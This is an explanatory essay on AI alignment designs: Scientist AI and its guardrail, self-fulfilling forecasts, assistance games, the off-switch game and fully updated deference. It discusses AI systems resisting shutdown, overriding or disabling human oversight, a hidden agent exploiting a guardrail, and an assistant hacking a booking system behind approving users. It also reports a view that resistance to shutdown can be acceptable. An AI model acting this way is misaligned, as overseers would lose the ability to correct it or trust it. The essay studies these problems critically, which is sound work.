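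*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) claims accuracy for its predictor only on statements that are definitely true or false. The predictor would record "Red is the best color" only as something a person said. "Does this policy exclude flood damage?" is a suitable question, but "Is this a good plan?" may not be, so somebody still has to decide which facts make a plan good.

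To avoid creating an agent, the developers would train the system on fixed data and never reward it for what happens after it answers. They couldn't even choose between versions by comparing the accuracy of their published forecasts, since this would favour versions that influence events. The system would keep no memory between questions, and users could ask it to assume that nobody will read the answer.

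Bengio and colleagues (2025) admit a weakness in the last precaution. If the assumption has zero probability given what the system knows, any answer is formally correct, and a hidden agent could choose whichever answer suited it. They suggest having a second copy of the system check whether releasing the answer might cause harm.

They also argue that theories with hidden agendas will receive little weight because such theories take longer to state. As with the engineer's imitator, a small weight is much less reassuring if an agent searches for actions that exploit it.

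### The 2026 safety argument

By July 2026, the proposal had a formal safety argument, but part of the design was still only a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues had not yet provided a finished algorithm for sorting the training data into facts and things people said.

The predictor would work behind a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. For example, if the chance of harm is one in 10,000 without the answer and one in 1,000 with it, releasing the answer multiplies the odds by about ten. A predictor counts as dangerous if it would still cause too much harm behind this guardrail. The central result is

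probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The case for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a harmful plan has to pass 20 safety checks, and a faulty predictor wrongly lets it through each one 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the plan passes all 20 with probability 10⁻²⁰. But if one mistaken belief decides every check, the probability is 10%. Bengio and colleagues exclude uncoordinated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also leave open whether the data is good enough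 for even an ideal predictor to recognise the relevant dangers.

*C* should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure *C*. The paper proves what follows if both numbers are small and gives informal reasons to expect that they are.

In 2016, Yudkowsky raised two objections to designs of this kind. One was that a system that only estimates probabilities might be unable to decide what to think about next, which would make it safe but useless. Scientist AI has a component for this, called the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that could help answer a question, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture.

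Yudkowsky also asked how an AI that only answers questions would prevent harm from somebody else's agent. Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI as a guardrail for such agents, but this helps only if the agents' developers install it. Their 2026 safety argument also doesn't cover misuse, agents built around the predictor, or interactions between several predictors, so the rival forecasts for the bank remain a problem.

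### When every forecast is accurate

If the oracle publishes a forecast of 100% and every depositor withdraws, the forecast is correct. The harm comes from choosing this forecast over another that would also have been accurate, and a better predictor could have made the same choice.

Whether optimisation caused the harm depends on how the oracle came to choose that forecast. Suppose developers tested several versions in public and kept the most accurate one. The version that predicted runs would have won, because it had no error and the calm version was off by two points. The developers would have selected an oracle for steering depositors, even if they thought they were selecting for accuracy. But if the oracle's criterion rated both forecasts equally and it happened to pick 100%, nothing selected it for causing runs, and the fault lies in the designers not having specified how it should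 choose between them.

In the 2026 version of Scientist AI, the predictor doesn't choose among forecasts that would each come true if published. Ordinary code around it may pick the safer one, using criteria that people can inspect. In the bank example, it would publish 4%. The system still steers the outcome, but does so because someone openly decided that it should.

Predictions of approval can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a town council trusts its oracle so much that it will endorse whichever of two flood plans the oracle says it will. Either prediction would be accurate. If the oracle predicts the worse plan, the council approves it, and the harm counts as overseer error even though the prediction caused the error. A counterfactual oracle would predict which plan the council would endorse on its own. This removes the oracle's influence on the vote, but if the council would have misjudged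 the plans anyway, the oracle will accurately predict that it would endorse the worse one.

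## Systems that infer values instead of predicting approval

The woman by the river would approve of the half-price policy, but she wants her house covered for floods. A value learner acts on what it infers she wants, and treats her approval only as evidence of what that is. If she has paid for flood cover every year and keeps sandbags in the garage, she probably likes the cheap policy because she hasn't read the exclusions, so the assistant renews the old one.

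Narrow value learning infers a person's preferences about the task at hand, and Christiano counted it among his act-based agents. Ambitious value learning tries to infer everything a person values, accurately enough for a machine to pursue it in situations nobody has met before. In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll (2018) makes a similar distinction between tasks like sorting objects on an assembly line and tasks with broad consequences. Carroll thinks a solution for every task looks impossibly hard, because it would have to capture a person's values, weigh different people's values against each other and follow those values as they change. A system that has learned a goal can outperform the person it learned from, which an imitator can't easily do, but optimising for a slightly wrong goal can be catastrophic.

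### The assistance game

Much of the research uses a model called the assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine act in the same world and share a reward, but at the start only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine has to infer this from what the person does, so it can gain by watching and asking. It gains nothing by fooling the person, since its reward depends on what the person wants rather than what they say about the result.

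Until recently, researchers had solved only toy versions of this problem, with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant couldn't see the house plan, so it predicted which block belonged in each place and what the person would do next, then searched for useful moves. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

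With a simulated builder, the assistant did about 26% of the building and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

The assistant needed a good model of the people it helped. Simulated builders that just pursued the goal efficiently predicted real builders poorly. One type finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The best assistants were trained with a simulated builder that combined planning with imitation of real players.

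*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. Over time, the person and the assistant together earn at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. But the assistant in these games sees the true reward after every round, whereas a real assistant sees only the person's reaction and has to interpret it.

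### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. Suppose the system at the waterworks is considering flushing the mains. It estimates a 60% chance that flushing is worth +10 to the engineer and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and let her decide. She knows which case it is but makes the wrong decision at rate *e*.

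Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring to her is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

If she never errs, deferring is worth 6, the most of the three options. Once *e* exceeds 43%, the system does better by switching itself off. The next table shows what happens as the system becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Belief that the action is good | Acting | Deferring | Stops deferring when *e* exceeds |
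|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% (switches itself off) |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% (overrides her) |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2.0% (overrides her) |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.2% (overrides her) |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a person is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides correctly, and is strictly better if the system is also unsure whether the action is good or bad. They also noted that deferring would be wrong in some cases, such as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler could switch it off.

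The system acts on its own estimates, so if it overestimates how often the engineer errs, it overrides her too readily. Private information has a similar effect, because a system that knows something she doesn't will expect more of her decisions to be wrong. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and others that such information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

Designers could make the system less sure than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) revisits the game with preference models learned from data. It concludes that when the person is imperfectly rational, the system will stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person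 wants. An ordinary neural network that outputs a single prediction does not do this.

### Obedience that wears off

The table suggests that a value learner will obey less as it learns more. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, showed this for a robot that takes a series of orders from a person who sometimes gives bad ones. A robot that acts on the preferences it infers from the orders can get better results for the person than one that always obeys. In the long run, it follows an order only when it is the best one available.

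That is an advantage if the robot's model of the person is right. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features the person cared about from the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still learned to outperform a blindly obedient one.

Suppose an insurance assistant's model of a customer includes price and cover but not how insurers have treated her. She tells the assistant to renew her policy, although another insurer, which she dislikes because of how it treated her, offers the same cover for less. The model includes no reason to renew, so the assistant treats her instruction as a mistake and buys the cheaper plan.

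Milli and colleagues proposed a test for such gaps. Under one common method of inference, a robot with a complete model should nearly always obey the first order it receives. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had that order come first. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did almost no harm when none were. The test can't detect a wrong model that still fits every order.

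### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the engineer's decision is the system's only source of information. Suppose instead that the system can disable the switch, find out for itself whether flushing the mains is good, and flush them only if it is. Its expected payoff is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 6 − 14*e* for deferring to the engineer. If she errs 5% of the time, investigating is better whenever doing so reduces this payoff by less than 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that other sources of information could create this incentive.

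Yudkowsky calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. A system that defers to people because they know something it doesn't has no reason to defer once it learns that thing. If it can foresee learning it, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The humans argue that it should let them switch it off, since only they know the colour. It asks them for the colour, and once they answer "red", their argument no longer applies.

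The entry *updated deference* considers some repairs. One is to give the system doubts that no observation could settle, but once it had learned all it could, it would pursue the average of the remaining possibilities, which amounts to a fixed goal. Another is to make human behaviour uninformative about the goal, but the system defers only if it expects people's actions to serve that goal. If their actions serve all the remaining possibilities at once, a more capable system could probably serve them all better. The system would also resist changes to the rule by which it learns. The entry suggests that a solution may need a system that expects its own reasoning to go wrong however much evidence it gathers, and nobody had shown how to build one.

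### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and co-wrote the off-switch paper, answered these criticisms in 2022. One was that nobody knew how to make a modern AI system play an assistance game. Russell said this applied only to systems based purely on deep learning, and that future ones might include more programmable parts. AssistanceZero, which combines a neural network with search, is later evidence for his view. But it doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's narrower objection. He doubted that anyone could specify goals outside environments that the programmers fully understand, and AssistanceZero worked on Minecraft houses, which are grids of blocks.

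Russell also thought that replacing a list of human values with a rule for learning them was real progress. People might be able to write such a rule without being able to list the values, just as someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write a program that does. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule would be much simpler than the values, but said that a system with an incorrect rule would not let anyone fix it.

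Russell argued that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so the system would ask permission unless observing was certain to be harmless. He said the system could become sure of terrible values only if its designers had given the true ones zero probability at the start. Yudkowsky replied that a system stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected that its best estimate at that point would still be far from what people value.

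Russell's last point was that if the system's final goal still delivered 99.9% of the value that the true one would, people would be far better off with the system than without it. That is right, but a small error in the goal can cause a much larger loss of value. For example, a system choosing insurance could have a goal that is nearly right except that it omits flood cover, and still pick the worst policy on sale.

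Some researchers accept that a value learner would resist shutdown and see nothing wrong with that. They argue that good parents don't obey a toddler who wishes them dead. The comparison fits a system that has learned the right values, but people want the off switch in case it hasn't. The dispute therefore depends on whether a system can end up with a wrong model of a person that the person can't correct.

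### How a model of a person goes wrong

Such a model can fit everything the person does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an explanation of behaviour into what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Suppose the woman buys the half-price policy. She may want flood cover and have overlooked the small print, or she may have chosen perfectly and want exactly what she bought. She might also want the opposite of what she bought and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and act from habit.

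One can extend each of these explanations to fit every choice she will ever make, so watching her longer doesn't help. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last three kinds are among the simplest, and that the sensible explanation has a counterpart of similar complexity in which all her wants are reversed. Their argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for describing explanations.

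A system that infers values from behaviour needs assumptions that behaviour can't supply, for example that regret is usually a sign of a mistake. Asking people what they want is sensible, but their answers are also behaviour, so the system needs an assumption about when to believe them. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they seem to share such assumptions. Designers have to choose some assumptions for the system, but this doesn't mean that no choice would work.

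Language models may already have absorbed many human values. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes an old worry that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a carefully built house of cards. Gemini, Google's language model, can say that the owner would want to keep it. Dragan, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, thought the hard part was turning such knowledge into the goal a system pursues. In one of her examples, a model was asked about a plan to make people merely think they were happy. It rejected the plan when it had to explain its answer, but endorsed it when it had to say only yes or no.

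Dragan was mainly concerned that developers learn goals from the kind of mistaken approval that chatbot users give. For example, a diner might give a thumbs-up without knowing that the assistant got the table by hacking the booking system and replacing someone else's reservation. She thought tracking uncertainty would help when a system picks up an accidental pattern, such as concluding from a few popular emojis that more are always better, but not when feedback is consistently wrong in one direction.

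Suppose a man wants to give up smoking but approves seven of the ten times his AI shopping assistant suggests cigarettes. The assistant starts with even odds that he wants to smoke and assumes that his answers match his wants 80% of the time. Each approval then multiplies the odds that he wants to smoke by four, and each refusal divides them by four. After seven approvals and three refusals, the odds are 4⁴, or 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If the assistant had correctly assumed that smokers who want to quit still approve 70% of the time, its estimate of the probability that he wants to smoke would be 43%.

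With the stakes from the off-switch game, an assistant that is 99.6% sure overrides anybody it expects to err more than 0.8% of the time, so it overrides this man, whom it expects to err 20% of the time. Even if it counts his later refusals as evidence, he has to refuse four times in a row before it stops buying. If the pattern continues for 20 decisions before he objects, he has to refuse eight times. The assistant represents its uncertainty throughout, but its false assumption about him makes that uncertainty shrink much too fast.

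Sometimes no action by the person can correct the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the person ignores its presence, so it expects someone who wants the tall shape to be equally likely to place the side block or the top block first.

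Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it only a 30% chance. If the person places a block at the side, the robot's estimate rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%. That is still below half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top, the robot's estimate for the tall shape rises to 100%, and it adds the side block. The robot builds the wrong shape whenever it initially gives that shape more than a two-thirds chance.

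Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that the person is trying to show it their goal. Under that assumption, someone who wants the tall shape would place the top block, so a side block means they want the wide shape. They prove that this gives the best possible play in games where the person can signal any goal without losing reward. Many real tasks don't meet that condition, and real people may not signal as the robot expects, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the method makes the robot more responsive regardless.

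*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to a basic assumption of assistance games, that a person has a utility function (a single scale that ranks all outcomes). The system can be uncertain about which function the person has, but not about whether one exists. If some values can't be compared on one scale, there is no true function for the system to find, however well it models the person's mistakes.

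### Right about her approval, wrong about her

In the insurance case, a value learner scores each plan by its estimate of how good the plan is for the woman. Suppose two versions of it both predict her approval perfectly, but one has an accurate model of her and the other wrongly models her dislike of the second insurer as an irrational grudge.

| Plan | Her approval (A) | Real value (V) | Estimated value, true model | Estimated value, false model |
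|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Disliked insurer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Half-price policy | 10 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Both versions avoid the half-price policy, which an assistant that maximised her approval would have bought, so both guard against that overseer error. But the version with the false model signs her up with the insurer she dislikes. It correctly predicted that she would give this plan a 3, so there is no prediction error, and the plan is worth 3 to her, so there is no overseer error. Its mistake was in how it inferred what she wants from her approval.

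When she complains, the assistant learns nothing, because it expected the complaint and had already attributed it to the grudge. More data about her approval wouldn't help, and neither would giving her more information, since she was right. The designers would have to change the assistant's assumptions about when she is mistaken.

They could require her approval as well as a high estimated value. If the assistant could buy only plans that she would rate at least 5, both versions would choose the renewal. This veto has to be separate from the assistant's estimate of her values, or the assistant will discount it as another of her mistakes. Even then, an assistant that inferred she was wrong about the insurer would have an incentive to change her mind.
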